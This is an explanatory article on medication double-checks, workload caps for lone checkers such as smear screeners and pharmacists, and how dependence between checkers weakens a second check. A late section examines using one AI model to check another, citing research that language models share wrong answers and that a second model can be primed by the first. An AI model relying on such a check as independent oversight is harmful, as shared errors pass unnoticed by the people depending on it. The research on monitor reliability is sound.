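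Randomised trials of electronic tools in general find a smaller benefit. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions to reduce medication* (2025) pooled nine trials and found a 15% lower risk of medication errors. Decision-support software, which warns or advises staff about an order, did particularly well. It can catch some errors that barcodes can't, such as a dose that is too high for the patient, and a hard stop can block such a dose. But the limit has to fit the patient, because a wrong dose within the permitted range will pass.

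Staff can also bypass a scanner. Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) reports that the safety organisation ECRI put barcode workarounds on its list of top patient safety concerns for 2024, because staff may be tempted to find another way when a label won't scan. Pharmacists in *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* found that scanning took longer than their earlier methods, although they thought the benefits outweighed the delay.

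### Letting one nurse check

The alternative also lets one nurse check most drugs alone and call a colleague when in doubt. Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan tried this in its intensive care unit after at least four projects in five years had failed to improve its double checks. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes double-checking software that locked the first nurse's computer until a second nurse signed. Finding the second nurse took 7.5 minutes on average and once took 32.

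In a pilot, the hospital stopped requiring double-checks for most high-risk drugs, but kept them for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition. In the following year, the error rate for the drugs in the pilot fell from 1.21% to 0.78%, and nurses spent 95% less time looking for a colleague. A longer evaluation, covering 40 months and 4,417 children, found no significant change in reported errors, deaths or length of stay, so the early fall may have been due to chance.

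That is only partly reassuring. The longer evaluation counted errors that staff reported, and a second nurse can notice and report errors that the first does not. Removing the second nurse could therefore lower the number of reported errors even while more errors reach patients. Deaths and length of stay depend on so many other things that a modest rise in drug errors would be hard to detect in them.

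Westbrook's article also gives a misleading summary of her team's 2026 simulation trial. In that trial, two nurses checking independently caught more of the planted errors than one nurse did, but the article says that nurses were 10% less likely to find errors when working in pairs than when working alone. The 10% seems to describe how each nurse in a pair performed individually, rather than how many errors both nurses missed.

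The trial's results by experience are more useful to a hospital writing a policy. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63.2% with a single check to 82.5% with an independent double check. Among less experienced nurses, it fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results weaken the case for a blanket rule, which would take about five extra minutes per set of drugs and give new nurses no clear benefit. They also weaken the case for leaving the choice to nurses, because in Sydney the least experienced were the most likely to ask for an optional check. A check that a nurse requests because something looks wrong may work better than one assigned by a researcher, but the trial didn't test that.

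When the Sydney results came out, Westbrook advised pharmacists to keep following the recommendations for independent checks until there was more evidence, according to Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors*. Some checks have purposes that error rates don't measure. All 82 English policies that Halligan and colleagues examined required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, partly to stop staff from stealing them.

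Nurses may also want a second signature for their own protection. *Single and Safe Intervention for MEDication administration (SaSI-MEDs)* (Halligan, 2025) notes that nurses from ethnic minority backgrounds face more disciplinary action after incidents. A hospital that moves to single-checking without changing how it treats mistakes would leave those nurses more exposed to discipline.

The same British research programme is preparing to test single-checking in the National Health Service. According to its entry in the trial registry ISRCTN (2026), double-checking costs the service an estimated £412 million to £1.28 billion a year. In a feasibility study due to run from September 2026 to April 2028, researchers will reduce routine double checks in six clinical services at three hospital trusts. Observers will count errors before and after the change, on doses that previously required two nurses,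 and record whether urgent drugs arrive sooner. The study has no randomised comparison group, and its main purpose is to find out whether a full randomised trial is practical.

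## The case for limiting the load on a lone checker

ISMP and its critics argue mainly about what a second checker adds. Many pharmacists, and the regulators of one kind of laboratory, worry more about the qualified person who checks alone and has too much to check. They want to limit that person's load or hire more staff to share it.

On Sunday 26 February 2006, a technician at Rainbow Babies & Children's Hospital in Cleveland prepared the salt solution for two-year-old Emily Jerry's chemotherapy. It should have contained 0.9% sodium chloride, which hospitals can buy in ready-made bags. According to ISMP's *Eric Cropp weighs in on the error that sent him to prison* (2009), the technician used three vials of 23.4% sodium chloride instead. Eric Cropp, the pharmacist checking the technician's work, approved the solution and signed a label that listed the concentration as 0.9%, so the nurse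 who gave it to Emily had little chance of noticing the error. Emily's brain swelled, and she died three days later.

The sources also agree that the pharmacy's computer had been down and orders had piled up. Drug Topics' *RPh second victim in Ohio drug error* adds that the preparation area was cramped, staff didn't strictly follow the incomplete protocols, and the concentrated saline was within easy reach. The hospital later changed its procedures and premises, but the state pharmacy board's investigators concluded that such conditions had played no part. The board permanently revoked Cropp's licence, and a court sentenced him to six months in jail for involuntary manslaughter.

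The explanation of how Cropp missed the error comes mostly from Cropp himself, whom ISMP staff interviewed in jail. He said he had taken no breaks and eaten nothing during the shift, and that he felt rushed because of a call to send the chemotherapy right away. Near the chemotherapy bag he saw an empty bag of 0.9% sodium chloride and assumed the technician had used it. He also saw a vial of the 23.4% solution but assumed it was left over from the previous order. He asked the technician whether she had used sodium chloride, and she said yes, which would have been true of either product. Cropp adds in *In My Own Words* that he had worked double shifts on the two previous days and had caught numerous other errors on the day of this one.

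Other evidence supports some of this. Michael Cohen, ISMP's president, wrote in PSQH's *An Injustice Has Been Done* (2009) that testimony to the board showed Cropp was short-staffed, and that the chemotherapy wasn't needed until much later that afternoon. But the hospital disputes a few of the conditions Cropp described, and ISMP doesn't specify which. The technician also wrote, in a statement that Paradies (2009) quotes from USA Today, that she had told Cropp the solution didn't seem right and he "shrugged it off". Cropp doesn't remember this conversation.

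Pressure may have contributed to the death, but a rested pharmacist might also have trusted the empty bag. A lighter load would have helped only if Cropp had used the extra time to do something different, such as finding the vials the technician had actually used or asking her what seemed wrong.

Pressure can also leave one person checking alone where policy calls for several. PSNet's *Chemotherapy Administration Safety Standards* describes a hospital where a pharmacist and then two nurses were supposed to verify chemotherapy, but staff skipped an essential step because of the fast pace and staffing conditions.

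### One hundred slides a day

The clearest legal limit on a checker's load applies to American laboratories that screen for cervical cancer. A screener, or cytotechnologist, examines a smear of cervical cells under a microscope for abnormal ones. The federal regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code, requires a senior specialist to confirm every smear that the screener considers abnormal. But most smears that the screener calls normal get no second look before the result goes out, so the screener is a lone checker for the most dangerous mistake, missing a cancer.

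The limit followed a scandal over laboratories known as "Pap mills". *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces the 1988 law behind the limit to a Wall Street Journal exposé of November 1987. Some laboratories had paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, some laboratories charged as little as $1 a smear in return for orders for more expensive tests.

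Several women died of cervical cancer after high-volume laboratories wrongly reported their smears as normal, according to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993). Three professional societies still opposed the law. Cytologists argued that the profession's own bodies had accredited none of the laboratories responsible.

The regulation allows a screener to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory. The screener must spend at least eight hours on 100 slides, an average of 4.8 minutes each, and someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. Laboratories may not use the maximum as a performance target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on that screener's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months.

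Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, estimated in Paxton's article that 95% to 99% of screeners had their personal limits set at the maximum. He had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners going over the limit, though he had found such cases himself with a calculator. When federal inspectors find a screener over the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen all of that person's slides from that day.

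The other main safeguard is rescreening. Before results go out, a supervisor or experienced screener must re-examine at least 10% of the cases called normal, including some from higher-risk patients. A rough calculation shows that this catches few of the missed cases.

Suppose a screener reads 12,500 smears in six months, which is 125 days at the limit of 100 a day, and 4% of them are abnormal. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) describes a manufacturer's study in which teams using ordinary microscopes called about 10% of abnormal slides normal. At that rate, the screener would miss 50 of the 500 abnormal smears. A random tenth of the smears called normal would contain about 5 of those 50, and the other 45 would be reported as normal.

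Rescreening is therefore more useful for measuring a screener's accuracy than for protecting patients, and even the measurement is imprecise. A screener who missed 15% of abnormal smears would have 7 or 8 misses in the rescreened tenth instead of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing more smears from high-risk patients would help somewhat. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, laboratories must also review any of her normal smears from the previous five years that they still hold, which gives them some delayed feedback.

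### How computers changed the count

Computer-assisted screening made it harder to count a screener's slides. In 2003, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a device that picks out the parts of each slide most likely to matter, and the screener looks only at those unless something seems wrong. The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with this device, and later 170 with a competitor's. But laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count a slide that the screener then examined in full, until the FDA clarified the method in July 2010.

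| What the screener examines | Counts as | Most that fit in a 100-slide day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole slide, without the computer | 1 slide | 100 |
| Only the areas the computer picked | 0.5 slide | 200 (170 on the competing device) |
| Those areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 66 |

A screener who has to fully review one slide in five will reach the limit after about 142 slides. This method sensibly gives a suspicious slide more time, but that slide also uses three times as much of the day's allowance as one that looks normal. A laboratory that wants to screen more slides therefore has a reason to discourage full reviews. Some in the field told Bredt that the second look should use less of the allowance, because the screener already has an impression of the slide.

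Newer systems use AI to choose the cells. Hologic's system shows the screener a gallery of images, normally 30 with another 30 available, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*. The screener must review the whole gallery before giving a result.

In Hologic's study, people using the system identified 81.5% of high-grade abnormalities and cancers as such, compared with 74.0% by microscope alone. They also wrongly put 5.2% of the less serious or normal slides in that group, compared with 2.8% by microscope alone. Hologic tells supervisors to set individual workload limits for people using the system.

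### Pharmacies limit hours and quotas

Pharmacists have asked for a similar limit for decades. More than 30 years ago, the National Pharmacists Association recommended a maximum of 15 prescriptions an hour, according to a University of Connecticut course on pharmacy law (Gianutsos, 2025). That allows four minutes per prescription, slightly less than a smear screener gets per slide.

In 2017, Chicago considered a limit of 10 prescriptions an hour after the Chicago Tribune tested local pharmacies with pairs of prescriptions that were dangerous together. Pharmacies gave no warning in 52% of the tests. Gianutsos writes that the city council approved the limit, but the headline of the newspaper report cited for this says only that Chicago "moves closer" to easing the workload, so the limit may never have become law.

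Meanwhile, the number of prescriptions dispensed by American pharmacies grew from nearly 4 billion in 2009 to 6.7 billion in 2022, and pharmacies now give many more vaccines. In a national survey released in 2022, nearly three quarters of pharmacists said they didn't have enough time to do clinical work safely. One chain pharmacist told a reporter about being reprimanded for verifying prescriptions too slowly, even though the extra care had caught several serious mistakes.

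States have responded with rules about working conditions. Gianutsos described these as of April 2025:

| State | Main protections |
|---|---|
| North Carolina | Shifts of at most 12 hours, with breaks in shifts of six hours or more |
| Illinois | Shifts of at most 12 hours, a 30-minute meal break and a further 15-minute break |
| California | No quotas at chains; the pharmacist on duty may close a pharmacy that is too short-staffed to be safe |
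| Ohio | A 30-minute break in shifts of six hours or more; a written answer to requests for more staff within 14 business days |
| Oklahoma | Pharmacists report inadequate staffing, and employers may not punish them for it |
| Virginia | Temporary emergency rules against production quotas, from late 2024 |

Virginia's emergency rules may have lapsed since then. Bills to ban quotas failed in New York, West Virginia and Illinois. Senator Richard Durbin called for nationwide policies after the Chicago investigation, but all the rules Gianutsos describes came from states, and none caps the number of prescriptions.

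Banning quotas is very different from the smear rule. A quota is a minimum that an employer demands, so banning it removes one reason to hurry but leaves the pharmacist with the same queue. The power California gives pharmacists to close the pharmacy comes closer to a real limit, but a pharmacist has to be willing to use it when patients are waiting and the employer will lose sales.

Breaks deal with fatigue more directly. In Britain, the pharmacist Elizabeth Lee was working ten-hour shifts without a break when she supplied propranolol, a heart drug, instead of the steroid prednisolone, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Former locum handed suspended jail term for dispensing error*. The patient died three days later, but the judge found that Lee was not responsible for the death.

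Enforcement is also harder in pharmacies than in smear laboratories. A laboratory must record how many slides each person examined and for how many hours, so an inspector can check compliance with simple arithmetic. In a pharmacy, the inspector has to judge whether there were enough staff, and California's board has found that pharmacies routinely break the rules and then fail to provide records. Pharmacy chains object to this kind of regulation altogether. One told Ohio's board to regulate the practice of pharmacy rather than the business.

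### When there is nobody else

A limit on workload does little for a nurse at a remote clinic or a pharmacist on a night shift, who may have few items to check but no colleague to ask. ISMP Canada suggests moving doses to times when shifts overlap, or training a care aide, the patient or a relative to help. But it would still want anyone checking a dose to be able to do the calculation independently, which rules out many of these helpers for the hardest checks.

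When no second person is available, the fallback is for people to check their own work, preferably after a delay or another task. A delay probably helps more with catching slips than with catching errors caused by a misleading label, because the label will look the same an hour later.

Ready-made products are a better substitute where they exist, because they leave fewer things to check. A premixed bag of 0.9% sodium chloride would have removed the step that went wrong in Cleveland. Cohen argues that mixing these base solutions from scratch is error-prone and that patients seldom need such exact concentrations.

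Scanning could also have caught the error, but Cropp writes that his hospital had no scanning system. It would have worked only if the technician had scanned the vials she used, because a scan of the empty bag would have given false reassurance.

Another option is remote verification. A pharmacist elsewhere reviews the order and sees the ingredients by photograph or video, so hospitals can have an independent checker without putting one in every building. But a photograph of Emily's finished solution beside the empty bag could have misled a remote pharmacist just as the scene misled Cropp, so the camera would have to show the vials before the technician used them. And if one remote pharmacist covers several hospitals at night, that pharmacist will be overloaded instead.

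### What a limit costs and where to set it

The obvious objection to a cap is that it costs money. Suppose one pharmacist fills 240 prescriptions in a 12-hour day, or 20 an hour. A cap of 15 an hour would require 16 pharmacist-hours, and a cap of 10 would require 24, which means a second pharmacist all day. According to the Los Angeles Times article, the smear limit similarly increased demand for screeners when they were already scarce, and their pay soared.

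Hospitals can lighten the load more cheaply by letting a trained technician do the final check after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Gianutsos reports that studies in hospitals and similar institutions found technicians at least as good as pharmacists at this check, and that the change let pharmacists spend one to five more hours a day on patient care. But few states allow it in community pharmacies. It also depends on training. Ohio made training and an exam compulsory for technicians after Emily's death.

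Higher costs can also hurt the people a limit is supposed to protect. According to *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA '88)* (1992), opponents of the stricter laboratory rules argued that higher prices would keep vulnerable women from being screened. This is a serious objection. If a limit raised the detection rate from 80% to 90% (invented figures), an 11% fall in the number of women screened would cancel the gain.

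Delay can also do harm, depending on the drug. Waiting would have done no harm in Emily's case, because the chemotherapy wasn't needed for hours, but a patient with a severe infection may not be able to wait for an antibiotic. The Ohio rules that protect pharmacists' breaks also require pharmacies to fill most new prescriptions within three business days, because patients had complained about waiting. An understaffed pharmacy may be unable to give pharmacists their breaks and still meet that deadline.

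Choosing the limit is also hard. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a national committee on cell screening, credits workload limits with much of the improvement since 1988, but told Paxton that the original figures had no scientific backing. She would start with the detection rate a laboratory wants and set the load accordingly, even if that meant only 40 slides a day. Starting with the detection rate is right, but the laboratory would have to know how detection changes with load, and such a low limit would be very expensive.

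Items also differ in difficulty. Moriarty complains that the federal rule treats cervical smears and thyroid samples alike, although the screening process differs. A pharmacy cap would have the same problem, because a repeat prescription for a familiar tablet and a child's chemotherapy would each count as one item. Regulators could give harder items more weight, as they did with computer-assisted slides, but each weight would need its own evidence.

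Specialists who addressed a federal advisory committee in 2012 wanted different changes to the 100-slide rule. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, argued that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, though not enough by itself. Roberson (2012) wanted more flexibility because the rule was older than automated screening.

States have disagreed as well. Paxton reported a limit of 80 smears a day in California. New York also set a limit of 80 for cervical slides, but the laboratory director could approve up to 96 for screeners with a good record. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the limit to the federal 100 and dropping the special approval. Supervisors would still have to set a lower limit for anyone who can't work accurately at that pace, but if Bredt's estimate is right, they seldom set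 one.

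## Is the second check independent of the first?

Capping one checker's load and paying a second person to check the same item both cost money. How much the second person adds depends on how much one person's failure on an item makes the other's more likely, which is called dependence. The calculation in which a check cuts a 10% error rate to 0.5% assumes no dependence, and real pairs of checkers are seldom close to independent.

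### How two people miss the same error

The most obvious reason two checkers make the same mistake is priming, where the second checker knows the first one's answer before working out their own. On the Sydney wards, only 1% of the required checks were independent. The usual remedy is to hide the first answer from the second checker, but both can still make the same mistake for several other reasons.

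The two checks may rely on the same wrong information. Suppose someone enters a child's weight in pounds in a field meant for kilograms. Two nurses who calculate the dose in separate rooms will both get 2.2 times the correct figure.

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, consider a similar problem, in which a technician sets up test equipment and uses it to calibrate three instrument settings. If each calibration independently had a 1% chance of going wrong, all three would be wrong about once in a million times. But they put the chance of setting up the equipment wrongly at 1% too, and that mistake would make all three settings seem to need adjusting. They guessed that nine technicians in ten would become suspicious when the second setting seemed off as well. That still leaves all three settings wrong once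 in a thousand times, rather than once in a million.

A confusing label makes two checkers more likely to miss the same errors, even if they never meet. If half of all errors are easy to spot and a checker misses 1% of them, while the other half involve a confusing label and the checker misses 9%, the checker's overall miss rate is 5%. But nine out of ten of the missed errors involve a confusing label, so a second checker with the same abilities will miss 8.2% of the errors that remain, not 5%. In the extreme case, every checker catches the same 95 errors in 100 and misses the other five. Both checkers then have a 5% miss rate, and the second catches nothing that the first missed.

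Deference causes harm later, when a junior checker has noticed the error but gives way to a senior colleague. ISMP also lists excessive trust in the person whose work is being checked and a tendency to stop looking once the first details seem right.

Finally, each person may rely on the other. The checker relaxes because the first person is usually right, and the first person relaxes because a check is coming. The usual calculation leaves out this second effect because it treats the original error rate as fixed. In an invented example, knowing about the check raises the original error rate from 10% to 12%, and trust in the first person raises the checker's miss rate from 5% to 10%. The share of items that leave with an error then rises from 0.5% to 1.2%.

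### Swain and Guttmann's formulas

Nuclear safety analysts have to quantify this dependence because their estimates of accident risk include operators who are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. Swain and Guttmann's handbook, whose final edition came out in 1983, gives five levels of dependence, with a formula for each. Each formula takes N, the checker's miss rate without any dependence, and gives the checker's miss rate on items the first person got wrong.

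| Dependence | Miss rate after a first failure | Miss rate if N = 5% | What remains of a 10% error rate | The same, if N = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 9.75% | 0.98% | 0.60% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 18.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 52.5% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The five formulas differ only in how far they move the miss rate from N towards 100%. They move it a twentieth of the way for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. So however good the checker is, the miss rate can't fall below 5% under low dependence, about 14% under moderate or 50% under high.

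When dependence between the two checks is high, a second checker who is five times as accurate only cuts the remaining errors from 5.3% to 5.1%. Keeping the same checker but reducing the dependence to low cuts them to 0.98%. A hospital that trains its second checkers without changing how they do the check may therefore get little for its money.

Choosing the level of dependence is a matter of judgement. Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and place, or when the two people have similar training, status and responsibilities. Analysts who can't decide between two levels should take the higher one. They should also doubt their own analysis if it makes a joint failure by worker and checker look extremely rare. The handbook calls zero dependence between a worker and a checker very unusual. Complete dependence between two people is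 also unusual, but less so.

The handbook illustrates the levels with a tax return. An accountant who receives a believable but false record of expenses cannot catch the error, so dependence is complete. Someone who checks their own arithmetic immediately, again adding each column from the top, has high dependence. Adding from the bottom instead reduces it to low but not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 in either direction. If the person waits a day and redoes the sums without looking at the old ones, the handbook allows zero dependence for arithmetic. But they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction on the form the same way the next day, so dependence remains high or complete for errors of interpretation.

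The fractions rest largely on expert judgement. The 1980 draft describes them as "interim values", chosen to give believable answers for nuclear plants. Logarithmic spacing of the levels was tried, but it made joint failures look implausibly rare. Even steps of a quarter were also tried, and rejected because the jump from zero to low dependence was much too large. Analysts were told to use real data instead of the formulas wherever they had any.

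Few people took up the invitation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, say the handbook's dependence values had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. They estimated dependence from the mistakes of student operators on a simulated reactor. In their eight example pairs of actions, failing the first raised the probability of failing the second by 20% to 100% of the gap between its independent value and certainty. The handbook's high level of dependence raises it by 50% of that gap.

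These estimates are very rough. Each comes from 12 to 16 trials in which both actions failed only once or twice, and a pair of actions that never failed together would have had an estimate of zero. The same student also performed both actions, so we can learn little from the results about two different people. In a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts identify what connects two failures before estimating a probability. That order seems better, though the method still requires judgement.

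The formulas can also be used to estimate how dependent the two nurses' checks were in the 2026 trial of simulated doses. Nurses working alone missed 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses each missed that share independently, both would miss about 11% of the errors, but the pairs missed 22.3%. This is close to the 22.5% given by the handbook's formula for high dependence.

Luck partly explains such a close match, but it is still striking because these nurses were following an independent procedure. Hiding the first nurse's answer from the second did not make their failures independent, perhaps because some of the planted errors were harder to see than others.

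The match also fails when the nurses are split by experience. The experienced pairs missed 17.5%, which is close to the rate expected under moderate dependence. The less experienced pairs missed more than a single nurse did. Dependence can't explain this, because even a completely dependent second checker would leave the miss rate unchanged. The cause could be chance, or it could be that people make less effort when they know somebody else is also checking.

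### Looking less or thinking less

Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. Unlike the other causes, it can lead two people to miss a visible error that either would have caught alone.

Several experiments have measured whether people supervising an automated process check it less when they share the task. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) compared people who believed they were working alone with people who believed a crewmate was also monitoring. The second group checked the automation less often and were more likely to miss its failures. According to *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), that study didn't compare how well a pair performed together with how well one person performed alone. Two slightly less diligent checkers might still catch more failures than one diligent checker.

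They tested this in their own experiment, which gave 36 people, nearly all students, three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. One job was to monitor an automated system that reported the state of a reaction chamber and proposed what to do about it. To check a report fully, participants had to click on two measurements and compare them with what the system reported. The other two jobs were unrelated to monitoring, so participants always had something else to do. The researchers told some participants that they alone were responsible for the monitoring, and others that a partner at the next workstation was doing it too and that only the team's result would count.

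Of 144 reports, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Between them, the two members of a pair checked 125 different reports, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. People working alone also checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less.

The loss came from people checking less often rather than from partners checking the same reports. If two people each checked as often as the solo participants did, and skipped reports at random, together they would cover about 137 of the 144. Two people who each checked 85 at random would cover about 119 or 120, so the real pairs did a little better than chance at checking reports their partners skipped. The automation never failed during the session, though, so the experiment measured how often people checked and not how many errors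 they caught.

In two experiments in Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected only their team to be evaluated found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person working alone. Participants who shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams caught more failures than one person did.

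This is the most encouraging result in the area because the remedy is so simple that participants only had to expect individual feedback. On a ward, it would mean recording what each nurse found before the two compare answers, which a joint signature does not do. The effect might wear off if the feedback never came, or if nobody had anything to report for months.

In hospitals, the checks usually happen one after the other, and the second person often knows how accurate the first person is. A 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey used this arrangement for quality checks on chemical products. When the first inspector made almost no errors, the second inspectors checked less and less often over time and missed more defects than people who inspected alone.

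Cymek then replaced the first inspector with a robot in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023). The analysis covered 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and bad soldering. The researchers blurred each image except for a small square that followed the mouse, so they could record which parts of the board a person looked at and for how long. About half the participants worked alone. The others received boards on which an industrial robot had apparently marked the defects, though it had not actually inspected anything. The marks were perfect for the first 240 boards, but missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

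People working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and spent about the same time on it, falling from 19 seconds per image at the start to 11. Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result.

People in the chemical plant looked less, while those working with the robot looked just as much but apparently thought less. Cymek and colleagues compare this with a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If Cymek and colleagues are right, a hospital would have to plant errors and see who finds them, because it can't detect the problem by timing its checks or confirming that the nurse opened the chart.

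The evidence that people thought less when working with the robot is thin, however. Nobody measured attention directly, and the difference in detection is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that the robot could not improve detection. Before the test, people working alone had also been finding real defects all along, while those working with the robot had gone through 240 boards without finding any defect it had missed. The second group may have stopped expecting to find anything, which could also happen to someone working alone.

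In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people who filled gift bags alongside a robot or another person showed no loss of performance. *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments on teams of people and AI, also found that the effect on effort varied. So a second checker will not always put in less effort, but it would be rash to calculate the value of their check from how well they perform alone.

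### Separating the person, the time and the method

Nuclear plants try to break these links when they put equipment back into service. Workers may close some valves and open others before maintenance, and afterwards somebody has to return each one to its normal position. According to Swain and Guttmann, up to three quarters of undetected errors in valve and switch positions occur during this restoration, when independent verification is also less likely.

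The handbook's checklist for maintenance procedures requires someone other than the person who did the work to verify each valve's position and sign for it. The verifier has to check the valve itself, not just the log or tag, because the first worker may have filled in the log correctly but turned the wrong valve. The procedure must also list every valve again with its new position, because a line such as "Reposition valves listed in Step 5" gives the verifier nothing definite to check against.

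This separates the two people and changes the method. In Nashville, the equivalent would have been to check the vials the technician had drawn from, because the syringe label recorded only what the technician believed was in the syringe.

American airline rules are stricter about who does the check. Under section 121.371 of the federal aviation regulations, nobody may carry out a required inspection of their own work. Section 121.374 adds that, for twin-engine aircraft on routes far from a suitable airport, an airline should not service the same critical system on both engines during one maintenance visit, because a mechanic who makes a mistake on the first engine may repeat it on the second. If the airline can't avoid this, it must use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one doing both. In either case, somebody must then run a test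 on the ground.

The aviation rule requires all three kinds of separation: different visits, different people, and a test that doesn't depend on either person's opinion of the work. The test can also catch errors that a second inspection may miss. If the maintenance manual is wrong, two mechanics and an inspector may all follow it correctly and still leave a bad seal in place, but running the engine can reveal the leak.

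Hospitals can copy some of this. A pharmacist can recalculate a dose by a different method, and a nurse can check the pump before hearing what a colleague entered. But a ward can't delay an urgent dose until the next day so that staff forget the first calculation, and it can't test the effect of an insulin dose before giving it to the patient.

### When the second checker is another AI model

A developer can have one AI model check another's work at very little cost, and seniority won't influence the check. But two large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may have learned from much of the same text, so using a model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent check.

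*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second dataset, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

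Agreement matters because a check that compares two answers misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose the first model gives 100 wrong answers and the second model is also wrong on 40 of those questions (an invented figure). If the models chose randomly among three wrong options, about 13 of the 40 errors would match and pass the check. At 60% agreement, 24 would. Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it can't be used to estimate the 40. If hard questions are hard for every model, the second model will be wrong on a larger share of those 100 questions than of questions overall.

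When both models were wrong, pairs from the same company agreed more often than pairs from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. Choosing a second model from a different company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

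More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A stronger second model makes fewer errors, but the ones it still makes are more likely to be the same as the first model's, so better models may not make better checkers.

The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct, which exaggerated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company. Better models lost marks on questions the key had wrong. Used as a checker, the model that supplied the key would miss errors it shared with the model being checked and raise false alarms about correct work.

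Those models are old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from checking a computer program or a drug order. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap in a newer test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

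The vote failed because the 15 models were wrong on the same cases, so adding a sixteenth of the same sort would hardly help. Some of the models were weaker than others, which lowered the vote's accuracy, but weakness alone would not do this much damage. Fifteen models that were each right 70% of the time, and failed independently, would produce a correct majority about 95% of the time.

All of this concerns models that answer separately. If the second model sees the first one's answer, that answer also primes the check. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses when a model will adopt a wrong answer from another system. If two systems are wrong equally often, the one whose mistakes resemble those the receiving model would have made anyway is more dangerous, because they are already plausible to that model.

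A developer who wants a second model to catch errors should therefore have it answer before it sees the first model's answer, and should measure how often the two fail on the same items rather than assume they make different mistakes. Where possible, the second check should rely on something other than a model's opinion, such as running a program's tests or looking up the statute. These checks can expose an error that every model shares, much as a ground test can expose a mistake that two mechanics have both made.

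## Does a heavier workload make a checker miss more errors?

The case for capping a lone checker's workload depends on busy checkers missing a larger share of the errors in front of them. But a busy checker can also let more errors through just by checking more orders. Suppose 1 order in 100 is wrong and a pharmacist misses 5% of the wrong ones, however many orders there are. On average, half an error gets through in 1,000 orders and two get through in 4,000. Splitting the 4,000 orders among four such pharmacists wouldn't help, because two errors would still get through on average.

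A cap on a checker's workload protects patients only if the miss rate rises with the load. The rate might rise because the checker has less time for each item, in which case the remedy is more staff or fewer items an hour. It might also rise because people tire over a shift, and breaks and shorter shifts would then help even at the same hourly pace. Many studies cited in favour of limits don't separate these explanations.

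### Checking against the clock

The most direct pharmacy experiment is by Reilley, Grasha and Schafer (2002), in *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task*. They trained 102 college-aged volunteers, who then spent two hours checking simulated prescriptions for errors. Some volunteers had 72 orders, or 100 seconds for each, and others had 120, or 60 seconds each. The group with 120 orders detected fewer errors, but the researchers called the decline modest.

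*The effects of mental workload on medicines safety in a community pharmacy*, Family's 2013 doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, gives more detail. The volunteers were psychology students, and nuts and bolts in medicine bottles stood in for the medicines. Most of the errors they missed were on the labels, and they were better at noticing a wrong product or quantity. Family suggests that the busier students may have deliberately skipped the labels to finish on time, which psychologists call task shedding.

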